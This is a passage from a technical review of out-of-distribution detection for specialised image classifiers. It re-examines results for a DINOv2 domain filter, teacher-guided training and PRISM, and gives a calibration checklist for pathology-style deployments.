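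These large gains make the choice of detector for foreign images much less important. On the fine-tuned ResNet-50, ReAct began 22 points behind KNN and ended less than two points behind it. AUROC also rose, from 84.9% to 99.1% for ReAct and from 91.1% to 99.2% for KNN.

Adding KNN on the ResNet-50 as a second stage after frozen DINOv2 improves detection of unknown classes by about 15 points and lowers detection of foreign images by less than two points.

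The published average excludes the Rock dataset, which makes the filter look better. Filtered KNN scored 52.5% on Rock, and including it would raise the average error from 2.5% to about 7%. Yoga, at 11.4%, accounts for nearly half of the error in the published average.

The gains are weak evidence for domain feature collapse, though Yang and colleagues present them as strong evidence. A very good first-stage detector would improve a poor second-stage detector no matter why the second one was poor.

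### Why Mahalanobis distance seems to gain so little

The filter's first stage doesn't depend on the detector that follows it. On Food, filtered KNN scored 2.3% on foreign images, so the filter must have rejected nearly all of them. But filtered Mahalanobis distance scored 39.1% with the same dataset and classifier, which would be impossible if the system really stopped at step 4.

The likely cause is how the evaluation combined the two stages. The published algorithm returns only "reject" or "accept", but AUROC and FPR@95 need one score for every image. The paper's text does not explain how the two stages became a single score. The code is in an anonymised supplement, so the explanation below is inferred from the published results.

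Suppose the evaluation added a fixed penalty to the score of every image that the filter rejected and left the other scores alone. On Colon, the filter rejects almost every foreign image, so nearly all foreign scores rise by the same amount, and so does the threshold that catches 95% of them. A known patch then counts as a false alarm only if the filter rejected it and the second-stage detector also gave it a high score. If $q$ is the share of known patches that the filter rejects, and the second-stage detector scores those patches like any others, then

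$$\text{FPR}_{\text{filtered}} \approx q \times \text{FPR}_{\text{alone}}$$

With $q = 1.15\%$, this formula reproduces all eight of the filtered ReAct results on Colon to within 0.1 points. The table shows five of the foreign sets, before and after filtering:

| Foreign set | ReAct | Formula | Mahalanobis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays | 41.0 → 0.4 | 0.5 | 16.7 → 8.9 |
| MNIST | 45.7 → 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 → 15.5 |
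| Places365 | 52.4 → 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.1 → 3.3 |
| Textures | 74.2 → 0.9 | 0.9 | 13.2 → 7.3 |
| SVHN | 77.2 → 0.9 | 0.9 | 15.6 → 8.6 |

If the evaluation had instead given every rejected image the same top score, ReAct's FPR@95 would be about 1.15% on every foreign set, so a penalty fits the reported results better.

For Mahalanobis distance, the filtered figure is between 52% and 58% of the original on all eight sets. A penalty large enough for ReAct could easily be too small for Mahalanobis distance, because energy scores usually differ by a few units, while squared Mahalanobis distances can differ by thousands. These differences can be so large because the method divides by variances that are close to zero in most of the ResNet-50's 2,048 directions.

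Two other patterns fit this explanation. The filter worked well with Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned DINOv2, which has only 384 features. It lowered the score on Food from 37.3% to 2.1%. On the contrastive ResNet-50, the filter helped much more on datasets with many training images. It lowered the score from 57.1% to 1.0% on Colon and from 64.4% to 2.2% on Tissue, but only from 23.8% to 21.6% on Butterfly and from 15.5% to 15.0% on Cards. With few training images, the estimated variance is tiny in many directions, which makes the distances especially large.

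If this is right, the 11.8% average is a poor guide to how the procedure would work in practice. A system that rejected images outright at step 4 should catch foreign images about equally well with any of the three detectors. Mahalanobis distance would then be a sensible second stage for the ResNet-50, since it had the best average on withheld classes.

### What the significance test shows

Yang and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the filter consistently improves KNN on foreign images. For each dataset and network, the test works as follows:

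1. In each of the five draws of withheld classes, subtract the filtered FPR@95 from the unfiltered one.
2. Rank the five differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the draws in which the filter helped, and compare the total with what chance would produce.

If the filter made no real difference, each of the five signs would be as likely to be positive as negative, so all $2^5 = 32$ patterns would be equally likely. The filter helps in every draw in only one of them, so the minimum p-value is 1/32 (0.03125), which the paper reports as 0.03 throughout. Yang and colleagues state that the filter helped in every draw on every dataset.

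The test measures the consistency of the gain, not its size. On the fine-tuned DINOv2, the average fell from 1.6% to 0.1% on Colon and from 72.1% to 57.9% on Rock. Both results have the same p-value, though the filtered detector is excellent on Colon and still very poor on Rock.

A single p-value of 0.03 would be modest evidence, especially among 33 tests. A standard correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.0015, which is only possible with at least ten draws. But there is little doubt that the filter helps, because it did so every time on eleven different datasets. How much it helps is still uncertain, and a developer would need the result of each draw to judge that. The test also covers only KNN on foreign images, so it doesn't show whether the filter harms detection of unknown classes.

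### The cost for unknown classes

On average, the filter barely changed the results for withheld classes with the fine-tuned ResNet-50. FPR@95 went from 64.4% to 64.3% for KNN, from 71.9% to 72.3% for ReAct and from 59.9% to 60.0% for Mahalanobis distance. Such small changes are expected, since the filter rejects about 1% of known images and lets most of the withheld ones through.

KNN on the fine-tuned DINOv2 is the exception. Its average rose from 61.9% to 65.2%, mostly because of gains on Butterfly (77.6% to 87.5%) and Cards (69.7% to 82.6%).

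The filter's rejections can't easily explain increases of 10 and 13 points in the false-alarm rate. If a developer keeps the threshold that caught 95% of the withheld butterflies before filtering, the system still catches at least 95%, because a filter can only add rejections. The false-alarm rate then rises by no more than the share of known butterflies that the filter rejects. To cause the increases, the filter would have to reject at least 10% of known butterflies and 13% of known cards, but its threshold was set to reject 1%. ReAct used the same network and filter, and its false-alarm rate fell slightly, from 69.4% to 69.3% on Butterfly and from 64.2% to 63.7% on Cards.

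More probably, the second stage changed. According to the paper's appendix, the filter's $k$ was limited to 50, 100 or 200. If the same limit applied to the second stage, filtered KNN may have used a different $k$ from plain KNN. The choice of $k$ matters most when classes are small, as in Butterfly and Cards. On withheld butterflies with the fine-tuned ResNet-50, filtered KNN scored 56.5% and plain KNN 67.0%, where lower is better. A filter that rejects 1% of images could hardly cause that difference either.

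The filter had similarly mixed effects on ReAct with the ResNet-50. It raised the score for withheld classes from 55.5% to 65.2% on EuroSAT but lowered it from 82.0% to 71.0% on Fashion. The average change is small because large gains and losses offset each other.

Tuning could produce such swings. Once a filter rejects nearly all the Tiny ImageNet pictures used for tuning, every setting of the second stage looks almost perfect, so the choice between them is nearly arbitrary. This too is an inference, but developers can easily guard against the problem by tuning the second stage on withheld classes, without the filter, and then keeping those settings fixed.

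### Rock, Yoga and the choice of threshold

The filter works badly on Rock. Adding it to KNN with the fine-tuned ResNet-50 only lowered the score on foreign images from 61.8% to 52.5%, while frozen DINOv2 alone scored 6.6%. The frozen features can therefore separate most foreign images from most rocks, so the main problem is the threshold.

Yang and colleagues blame outliers among the training images. The Rock dataset includes landscapes and a marble countertop, which are far from the close-ups that make up much of the dataset. Yang and colleagues report typical thresholds $t_d$ of about 0.47 for Colon, 1.08 for Food and 1.78 for Rock.

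These numbers are easier to interpret as angles. They are probably squared distances, because Faiss, a common library for nearest-neighbour search, returns squared distances according to Faiss' *MetricType and distances*. The Python library detectors, for example, divides its KNN features by their length before passing them to Faiss. The squared distance between such vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the thresholds correspond to angles of about 40 degrees for Colon, 63 for Food and 84 for Rock. If Rock's threshold of 1.78 were an ordinary distance, the angle would be 126 degrees, which seems implausibly large between images of rocks.

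Two unrelated feature vectors are typically at roughly a right angle. On Colon, a foreign image fails the check if it is just 40 degrees from its 50th nearest neighbour. On Rock, it fails only if it is almost completely unrelated to all but its 49 nearest training images.

Very few images determine the Rock threshold. The dataset has 1,245 training images, so only about 12 lie beyond the 99th percentile, about 25 beyond the 98th and one beyond the 99.9th. Setting $k = 50$ adds to the problem, because a group of 30 similar landscapes would all count as outliers. Each one's 50th nearest neighbour has to come from outside the group.

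The next table shows how the percentile changes the results for foreign images with KNN on the fine-tuned ResNet-50. The last column assumes that the filter rejects exactly the intended share of known images.

| Threshold | Average without Rock | Rock | Known images rejected per 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 98th percentile | 2.2 | 27.9 | 200 |
| 99th percentile | 2.5 | 52.5 | 100 |
| 99.9th percentile | 7.7 | 60.1 | 10 |
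| No filter | 25.8 | 61.8 | 0 |

Moving to the 98th percentile nearly halves the error on Rock and hardly affects the other datasets. At the 99.9th percentile, the filter barely helps on Rock.

But a better percentile can't fully solve the problem, because some rock pictures are as far from the rest of the dataset as some foreign images are. Frozen DINOv2's false-alarm rate of 6.6% is the average share of rocks it must reject to catch 95% of a foreign set, which amounts to about 660 of every 10,000 legitimate rocks. Measuring distance differently doesn't help much either, since Mahalanobis distance on the same frozen features scored 7.2% in Yang and colleagues' later experiments.

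The developer then has to decide what the classifier is for. If it will only receive close-ups, removing landscapes and countertops from the training set narrows the domain and lowers the threshold. If it has to recognise marble in a kitchen, the domain is too broad for a strict filter.

Yoga is a milder case of the same problem. Frozen DINOv2 scored 1.7% on foreign images, so catching 95% of them requires rejecting slightly more than the 1% the filter allows. With the fine-tuned ResNet-50, the filter lowered KNN's score from 33.7% to 11.4% and ReAct's from 39.2% to 22.8%. The yoga images also vary in setting, and there are only about 2,300 for training, so about 23 of them determine the threshold.

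Frozen KNN's FPR@95 is a useful predictor of how well the filter will work. If it is below $1 - p$ on a foreign set, the filter should catch at least 95% of that set. On Colon, Tissue, EuroSAT, Food, Garbage, Plant and Butterfly, frozen KNN averages 0.6% or less, and filtered KNN on the ResNet-50 scores 2.3% or less. Rock, Cards, Fashion and Yoga have frozen scores above 1%, and all but Fashion have much more error left after filtering than the first seven.

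FPR@95 measures only indirectly how many foreign images the filter stops. If the filter stops 90% of a foreign set, the second stage must catch half of the remaining images to reach 95% overall. If the filter stops 50%, the second stage must catch 90% of the rest. The share of foreign images that the first stage rejects would be simpler and more useful, but Yang and colleagues' results tables don't include it.

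### False rejections in daily use

A filter with its threshold at the 99th percentile rejects about 1% of legitimate images, however well it separates domains. Yang and colleagues call this a performance cap and give the minimum false positive rate as $1 - p$, where $p$ is the threshold percentile written as a fraction.

Their own results for filtered KNN, 0.2% on Colon and 0.1% on Plant, are below that minimum. A fixed penalty would explain this too, since a known patch that the filter rejects counts as a false alarm only if its second-stage score is also high. In a real system that stops at step 4, every such patch is a false alarm, so the true false-rejection rate on Colon is about 1%, not 0.2%.

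Suppose a pathology service processes 10,000 patches a day and 10 of them are foreign. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the filter rejects about 100 legitimate patches. If it works as well as it does on Colon, it also rejects nearly all of the 10 foreign ones, so only about one in eleven rejected patches is foreign.

This may still be acceptable, because a person can tell a digit or an X-ray from a tissue slide at a glance. Checking 110 patches at three seconds each takes under six minutes. The second stage creates more work. If its threshold accepts 95% of known patches, it flags about 495 of the remaining 9,890 legitimate patches, and a pathologist must decide whether each one shows an unknown tissue.

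A narrow domain allows a higher percentile for the threshold. Frozen DINOv2's FPR@95 on Colon was 0.1% or less for every foreign set, so a threshold at the 99.9th percentile should still catch at least about 95% of foreign images, and would reject about 10 legitimate patches a day instead of 100. Ready-made software may use a much lower percentile. DataEval's *OOD KNN*, an open-source detector that uses the average distance to the 10 nearest neighbours, sets its threshold at the 95th percentile by default, which would reject about 500 legitimate patches a day.

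### Training images or held-out images

Yang and colleagues set the threshold using the same training images that serve as neighbours. This can make the threshold too low, because a training image may be closer to the rest of the training set than a new image is.

The error should often be small for the frozen network. DINOv2 never trained on these images' labels, so training has not pulled their features into tight clusters. The 1.15% rejection rate inferred for Colon is also close to the intended 1%. The same shortcut would be much riskier in the second stage, because a fine-tuned classifier can memorise its training images, as the Food classifier seems to have done.

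When the training distances are calculated, each image counts as its own nearest neighbour unless the code excludes it, so the "50th" neighbour is really the 49th. This hardly matters with $k = 50$, but with $k = 1$ every training distance would be zero and the filter would reject almost everything.

Related images are a bigger concern. Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so each has many close neighbours in the training set, while a patch from a new patient has fewer. Holding out random patches doesn't solve this, because patches from the same slide end up on both sides of the split. The developer has to hold out whole patients, and preferably a whole laboratory.

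Domain Bench doesn't test this situation. A new stain or scanner could push many legitimate patches over the threshold at once. The filter would then stop the classifier from working at a new hospital, even if the classifier could handle the slides.

Small calibration sets also make the rejection rate uncertain. With 1,245 independent images and an intended rate of 1%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%. With 10,000 images, the standard error falls to about 0.1 points.

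### Domains that DINOv2 may not know

DINOv2's training data was so broad that it may have included pictures like the digits, house numbers and photographs in the foreign sets. A filter could therefore perform better in the benchmark than on an unfamiliar kind of image. Yang and colleagues test this with chest X-rays, which they consider outside DINOv2's training domain. Frozen KNN separated X-rays from colon patches with an FPR@95 of 0.1%. Adding the filter to the fine-tuned ResNet-50 lowered the FPR@95 on X-rays from 12.4% to 0.2% for KNN and from 41.0% to 0.4% for ReAct.

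The result is encouraging, but the test may be easy. Chest X-rays are grey and show large shapes, while stained tissue is purple and pink with fine texture. A network could separate them by these differences alone, without having learned anything about medicine. Colour can't be the only reason for DINOv2's success, because the kidney images in Tissue are greyscale too. Frozen KNN's average on Tissue over all eight foreign sets rounds to 0.0%, so its score on X-rays can't be higher than about 0.4%.

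DINOv2 may also have seen medical images during training. Yang and colleagues treat X-rays and tissue slides as unseen, but they don't report searching DINOv2's training data for them. A stronger test would use images from a sensor whose images are rare on the web, or images made after DINOv2 was trained.

The filter probably has the most trouble with domains that resemble the training domain. Domain Bench doesn't test the colon classifier on stained tissue from other organs, although slide contamination makes such tissue one of the more realistic sources of foreign images in pathology. Frozen KNN's poor results on withheld colon tissue show that it struggles with tissue of the same stain and magnification. Bladder or placenta might be somewhat easier to detect than withheld colon tissue, but not necessarily as easy as an X-ray.

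### A calibration checklist

1. Write down what belongs to the domain. For the colon classifier, decide whether slides from other laboratories, scanners and stain batches must pass. Include examples of everything that must.
2. Sort the training images by $d_{50}$ and look at the most distant 2%. Remove mislabelled and irrelevant pictures. If the rest are legitimate and varied, expect the filter to be weak.
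3. Set the threshold on held-out images from patients or sites that contributed nothing to the stored features. With $n$ held-out images, use the distance ranked $\lceil (n+1)p \rceil$ from the smallest. If future images come from the same distribution, the expected false-rejection rate is then at most $1 - p$. At the 99th percentile this requires at least 99 images, but several thousand give a much steadier rate.
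4. Choose $p$ from the number of false rejections that staff can check. Multiply the daily number of images by $1 - p$, and compare the result with the number of foreign images expected.
5. Count how many foreign images the filter rejects, separately for each likely source. Include nearby domains, such as other organs with the same stain, and don't use the same foreign images to choose $k$ or $p$.
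6. Tune the second-stage detector on withheld classes with the filter switched off, and keep those settings when the filter is on.
7. Reject filtered images outright instead of adding a penalty to their scores. Then set the second threshold for the total false-alarm rate. For a total of 5% with a filter that rejects 1%, the second stage may flag about 4% of the known images that reach it.
8. Record the daily rejection rate of each stage. If the filter normally rejects 100 patches a day and suddenly rejects 400, look at the patches before changing the threshold, since the cause could be misrouted files or a new scanner.
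9. Repeat steps 3 to 5 after any change of scanner, staining procedure or image processing, and after replacing the frozen model.

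## Alternatives to a separate filter

The domain filter runs a second network on every image while the classifier is in use. A developer can avoid this by using the second network only during training, by reading earlier layers of the classifier, or by training the classifier on foreign images.

### How teacher-guided training works

Yang and colleagues introduced teacher-guided training in March 2026. The classifier, or student, learns its labels as usual. It also learns to predict part of what a frozen DINOv2, the teacher, computes for each training image. The procedure is as follows:

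1. Run the training images through the teacher. Compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and the overall mean $\mu$.
2. For each image, subtract $\mu$ from the teacher's feature vector $u$, then remove the directions in which the class means differ.
3. Attach a small helper network $h$ to the student. Its task is to predict this remainder from the student's feature vector $z$.
4. Train the student and the helper together.
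5. Discard the teacher and the helper, and use any post-hoc detector on the student's features.

To remove the class directions, Yang and colleagues put the vectors $\mu_c - \mu$ side by side in a matrix $U$ and compute

$$P = U(U^\top U + \epsilon I)^{-1}U^\top \qquad\qquad u_{\text{dom}} = (I - P)(u - \mu)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that ensures the inverse exists. With six tissue types, this removes at most five of DINOv2's 384 directions. The loss is

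$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(h(z),\, u_{\text{dom}})\big)$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the labels. The second is zero when the helper's prediction points in the same direction as the remainder. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the main experiments.

For example, suppose the teacher had only three features: cell arrangement, darkness and purple tint. Muscle patches average (3, 2, 5) and fat patches average (1, 2, 5), so the overall mean is (2, 2, 5) and only the first feature separates the classes. A muscle patch with features (3.4, 2.6, 4.2) becomes (1.4, 0.6, −0.8) after subtracting the mean, and (0, 0.6, −0.8) after removing the class direction. If the helper predicts (0, 0.8, −0.6), the cosine is 0.96 and the second term of the loss is 0.04.

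Subtracting the mean also removes the purple tint of 5 that both classes share, even though this kind of feature marks the domain. The student learns how training images differ in tint and darkness, but it doesn't have to learn what they have in common. It also receives no foreign images during training, so the loss doesn't determine which features it will compute for a digit. Teacher guidance probably works by giving the student more varied features, some of which happen to respond to foreign images.

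The method is a change of direction for the group. Three months earlier, in *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues had argued that extra training losses can't guarantee that a classifier keeps domain information, because the label loss usually dominates when the two conflict. But their evidence came from supervised contrastive training, which replaces the usual loss, so they hadn't tested adding a loss to the usual one.

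### What the guidance gains

This table gives the average FPR@95 over eight datasets, without and with teacher guidance. The recalculated row averages the per-dataset figures in the supplement.

| Detector | ResNet-50, foreign | ResNet-50, withheld | DINOv2, foreign | DINOv2, withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KNN | 35.0 → 22.7 | 70.3 → 68.4 | 31.9 → 30.0 | 66.9 → 66.0 |
| Mahalanobis, as published | 25.6 → 13.9 | 70.1 → 59.1 | 22.3 → 21.5 | 68.3 → 64.2 |
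| Mahalanobis, recalculated | 22.5 → 15.6 | 68.4 → 63.2 | 22.9 → 21.5 | 68.7 → 64.2 |
| ViM | 26.4 → 15.7 | 70.1 → 60.7 | 22.6 → 22.2 | 64.1 → 59.1 |
| MSP | 51.3 → 42.2 | 73.0 → 66.7 | 52.5 → 44.4 | 73.0 → 66.2 |
| Energy | 52.7 → 41.7 | 73.9 → 67.5 | 47.7 → 38.9 | 70.7 → 65.3 |
| ReAct | 51.9 → 37.6 | 73.0 → 71.5 | 45.8 → 38.0 | 72.4 → 65.6 |

The published figures contain several errors. For KNN on foreign images with the ResNet-50, the abstract gives a gain of 12.87 points, and the text gives a guided score of 20.06%. The main results table gives scores of 34.98% and 22.71%, a gain of 12.27 points, and the per-dataset figures confirm both scores.

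The Mahalanobis discrepancy is more serious. Yang and colleagues report a fall from 25.55% to 13.94%, a gain of 11.61 points, but their per-dataset figures average 22.5% and 15.6%, a gain of 6.9 points. For withheld classes, they report a gain of 11.05 points, but the per-dataset figures give 5.2. Their guided Mahalanobis score for withheld classes, 59.07%, is identical to ViM's score with the guided DINOv2, which does match ViM's per-dataset figures, so someone may have copied it into the wrong cell. Guidance still helps Mahalanobis distance on average, but by roughly half as much as the paper reports.

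Guidance also caused some large losses that don't show in the averages. On Fashion, it raised the energy detector's FPR@95 on foreign images from 15.8% to 53.7%, and MSP's from 19.7% to 53.7%. Mahalanobis distance got slightly worse on Garbage and Yoga. The Garbage result had a standard deviation of 34 points between draws, so one bad draw probably accounts for most of its average.

Across all eight datasets, the rank correlation between the gain in effective rank and the gain in detection is only 0.31 for KNN. Yang and colleagues write that detection improves in proportion to the increase in effective rank, but their chart covers only five of the datasets. On Garbage, guidance lowered the average effective rank from 79 to 65.

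Classification accuracy rose by 1.4 points on average. It improved most where the ordinary classifier was weakest, from 66.5% to 74.2% on Rock and from 52.9% to 57.8% on Food. On Colon, Tissue, Fashion and EuroSAT it changed by less than 0.2 points, and on Yoga it fell from 84.8% to 80.7%. The authors suggest that the second task may conflict with the fine distinctions between poses. These are the best accuracies from three seeds, so a typical run may gain less.

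### Why DINOv2 students gain less

With a DINOv2 student, guidance clearly improved logit-based detectors but barely changed KNN and Mahalanobis distance on foreign images. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the student and teacher having the same architecture and starting weights, which leaves the student little to learn from the teacher.

That is true at the start of training, when the remainder is a fixed linear function of the student's own features, so the helper could compute it without changing the student. But the loss rewards the student for keeping this information, so fine-tuning should have preserved it. Yet KNN scored 30.0% on the guided student, compared with about 1% for detectors on the frozen teacher. Either the student kept the teacher's behaviour only on training images, or it kept the information in directions too small to affect KNN's distances. The loss allows both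 because it measures only whether the helper can recover the remainder for images from the training domain.

### Sensitivity to the weight

Yang and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ only on EuroSAT, with the ResNet-50. These are the FPR@95 figures for foreign images:

| Detector | No guidance | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KNN | 31.4 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
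| Mahalanobis | 13.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Energy | 50.1 | 21.3 | 10.3 | 23.1 | 19.8 |
| ReAct | 54.4 | 36.1 | 28.7 | 14.8 | 14.6 |

Every weight did much better than no guidance, so a developer can benefit without finding the best one. The best weight depends on the detector and the kind of OOD image. For withheld land-use classes, Mahalanobis distance did best at 0.5 (37.5%) and MSP at 1.5 (33.2%). Guidance helped KNN more on EuroSAT than on any other dataset, so a poorly chosen weight may help less elsewhere.

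### Teacher guidance against the filter

The 2026 paper doesn't include the domain filter among its baselines, but the two papers share eight datasets and report almost identical scores for plain KNN on the ResNet-50, so their results can be compared fairly directly. The figures are again FPR@95 on foreign images.

| Dataset | KNN alone | Filter, then KNN | Guided, KNN | Guided, Mahalanobis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
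| Colon | 13.3 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Tissue | 31.5 | 0.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| EuroSAT | 31.4 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Fashion | 14.9 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| Food | 62.8 | 2.3 | 50.5 | 35.2 |
| Garbage | 31.8 | 2.1 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| Yoga | 33.9 | 11.4 | 28.3 | 31.7 |
| Rock | 60.4 | 52.5 | 40.4 | 33.9 |
| Average | 35.0 | 9.0 | 22.7 | 15.6 |

KNN is a poor choice of detector for a guided classifier. With KNN, the filter outperforms guidance on seven of the eight datasets, including by 48 points on Food. With Mahalanobis distance, guidance comes within 1.3 points of the filter on Colon, Tissue, EuroSAT and Fashion, the four datasets that each come from one kind of sensor or image format. Even that gap may not be real, because a filter that rejects images outright has a false-alarm rate of about 1% on Colon, not 0.2%.

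The filter is far more reliable on photographs. Even on rock, the apparent exception, it scores 27.9% with its threshold at the 98th percentile, which is better than either guided result.

When both methods use Mahalanobis distance, guidance appears to perform better on average (15.6% versus 17.4% for the filter). This comparison is unfair to the filter because the way the evaluation combined the two stages' scores probably hurt its Mahalanobis results.

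Guidance works better than the filter for unknown classes, because the filter can't catch them when the image comes from the right domain. On Colon, guidance lowered KNN's score on withheld tissue from 40.1% to 30.1% (lower is better) and Mahalanobis distance's from 40.6% to 26.4%. On EuroSAT, it lowered ViM's from 50.4% to 27.8%. But it raised Mahalanobis distance's score on withheld kidney tissue from 91.3% to 93.5%, and it made KNN worse on four of the eight datasets.

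Guidance requires retraining the classifier and running DINOv2 on every training batch, but adds no computation once the classifier is in use. The filter requires no retraining, but DINOv2 must keep running for as long as the filter is in use. A developer who has the resources for both could put a filter in front of a guided classifier, which should combine the filter's results on foreign images with the guided classifier's better detection of unknown classes. Neither paper reports a test of this combination.

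### PRISM

PRISM needs neither retraining nor a second network. Krumpl and colleagues introduced this post-hoc detector in September 2026, in the paper whose CIFAR and ImageNet comparisons appeared earlier. It follows these steps:

1. Take the output of several layers, from early to late. For a ResNet, these are the ends of its four main stages.
2. Average each output over all positions in the image, divide the resulting vector by its length, and join the vectors into one long vector $z$. For a ResNet-50, $z$ has 3,840 entries.
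3. Find the mean $\mu$ of these vectors over the training images, and the 512 directions in which they vary most. These directions form the columns of a matrix $W$.
4. Split each new image's vector into a part inside those directions, $v = W^\top(z-\mu)$, and a remainder $r = (z-\mu) - Wv$.
5. Multiply the squared Mahalanobis distance of $v$ to the nearest class by the squared length of $r$:

$$S_{\text{PRISM}} = \Big[\min_c\,(v-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_c)\Big]\cdot \lVert r\rVert^2$$

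Here $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma$ are the class means and shared covariance matrix of $v$. The first factor detects images with an unusual combination of familiar features, and the second detects images with features that are rare in the training set.

Multiplying the two factors avoids having to put them on a common scale. Suppose a known image and a foreign image both have a distance of 500, but their squared remainders are 0.02 and 0.2. The product is 10 for the known image and 100 for the foreign one. The sums would be 500.02 and 500.20, and ordinary variation in the distance would hide the difference. The drawback of multiplying is that an image with almost no remainder gets a low score however large its distance is.

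Unlike the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, PRISM joins the layers before scoring, so it needs no OOD examples to weight them. Krumpl and colleagues used the same settings for every benchmark and compared PRISM with 22 other detectors. The table gives the average AUROC for some of them.

| Detector | Natural photographs | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 81.5 | 57.8 | 73.1 | 70.8 |
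| ReAct | 79.3 | 60.2 | 84.3 | 74.6 |
| KNN | 86.0 | 75.5 | 92.5 | 84.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8 | 83.5 | 95.3 | 86.5 |
| GRAM | 87.5 | 75.1 | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 74.8 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 89.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 | 89.1 |
| PRISM | 90.4 | 94.9 | 96.6 | 93.9 |

The medical column uses OpenMIBOOD, and the industrial column uses ICONIC-444. The original medical benchmark lacked wholly unrelated images, and Krumpl and colleagues added some, such as everyday photographs given to the stained-cell classifier. On the surgical videos, where KNN and ReAct had scored many out-of-distribution frames as in-distribution, PRISM had an AUROC of 92.6%, compared with 73.7% for Mahalanobis distance and 51.1% for KNN.

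PRISM also varied less between networks. On the industrial images, GRAM fell from 97.6% with a ResNet-18 to 88.8% with a small transformer, while PRISM fell from 96.6% to 94.7%. Over 140 combinations of classifier and OOD set, PRISM had an average rank of 3.0 among the 23 detectors, followed by GRAM at 6.3. Krumpl and colleagues tested significance as if the 140 results were independent, but many come from the same classifier, so their test overstates the certainty of PRISM's lead, though the lead is still large.

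PRISM is weak at detecting unknown classes that resemble the known ones. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 70.6%, compared with 78.0% for KNN and 78.5% for MSP. But when the same classifier received stained cells, PRISM had 94.5% and KNN 73.0%. On the industrial task with 324 foods, ReAct and energy both did about four points better than PRISM. The colon classifier would therefore probably need a different detector for withheld tissue, while PRISM would replace the filter.

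PRISM may also flag known classes after a harmless change in appearance. Part of its high score on stained cells could come from detecting a new scanner, as with the older multi-layer detector.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, PRISM added less than 1% to the running time for batches of 16 images or more. Its average AUROC hardly changed with the number of directions, staying between 93.0% and 93.5% for 128 to 768 directions.

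### Whether the domain information is really lost

PRISM's results show that a specialised classifier still contains plenty of information about the domain, at least in its earlier layers. This is consistent with the theorem about domain feature collapse, which concerns only the final feature vector, because later layers can discard information that earlier layers represent.

Early layers are also close to the pixels, which differ between a photograph and a stained cell, so good detection from those layers doesn't show that training preserved any information. Running PRISM on a network with random weights would be a useful control. If it worked nearly as well, the information would come from the image and depend little on what the classifier had learned.

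The results weaken a practical claim by Yang and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that a domain filter must work in a pretrained model's feature space because supervised features cannot provide the information it needs. That may hold for some classifiers' final features, but it doesn't seem to hold for the network as a whole. Krumpl and colleagues didn't test PRISM on Domain Bench, so how it compares with the filter is unknown. Anyone with the trained Domain Bench classifiers could make this comparison without retraining them.

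### Background features and auxiliary images

Ding, Pang and Shen's *Background Matters* takes a more direct approach. It learns background features from the training images and uses them alongside the features that identify the content. This suits images with a clear background, such as those of objects on the sorting machine's blue surface, but it is less obvious what a detector would learn from a colon patch, where tissue fills the frame. The features also come only from in-domain images, so their response to a foreign image is as uncertain as with teacher guidance.

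Training with auxiliary OOD images removes that uncertainty for the kinds of image in the auxiliary set. The standard method, Outlier Exposure, adds a loss that is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on an OOD image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\log p_j$$

If a six-class colon classifier gives an image of a digit a 92% probability of belonging to one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other five, the loss is about 3.5. The loss is lowest, at about 1.8, when all six classes have equal probability.

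Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add a loss on the features themselves. It is the average absolute cosine between an OOD image's feature vector and the final layer's weight vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sep}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\lvert\cos(z, w_i)\rvert$$

Minimising Wu and colleagues' loss pushes OOD features into directions that the known classes don't use. Neural collapse helps here because if six classes occupy only about six of 2,048 directions, the rest are free for foreign images, although training still has to send them there. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, Wu and colleagues reported an average miss rate of 29.6%, 8.2 points lower than with Outlier Exposure alone.

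The method was tested on CIFAR and ImageNet, not on single-domain datasets. For the colon classifier, X-rays and photographs would be easy to collect as auxiliary images, and they might work well because the foreign images don't need to resemble tissue. Unknown tissue is harder to cover, since nobody can collect examples of a class they haven't anticipated. A detector trained this way may also miss kinds of foreign image that its auxiliary set lacks. The network that screened chest X-rays in the Moscow trial was a separate model based on a similar idea.

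### Choosing by constraint

When retraining is impossible, the choice is between the filter and PRISM. There is direct evidence that the filter works on single-domain datasets, and it can be used even with a closed commercial classifier because it needs only a collection of legitimate images. PRISM needs labelled training images and access to the classifier's internal layers. If these are available, PRISM is worth testing first, since it takes less computation to run and a good result would make the second network unnecessary.

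If the system can't run a second network but the developer can retrain the classifier, teacher guidance with Mahalanobis distance is a good option for images from a single sensor, though it is much less convincing for photographs. The developer could also keep DINOv2 frozen and train only a final layer on top of it, so that the classifier and the filter share the same features, but would have to check that this classifies the known classes accurately enough.

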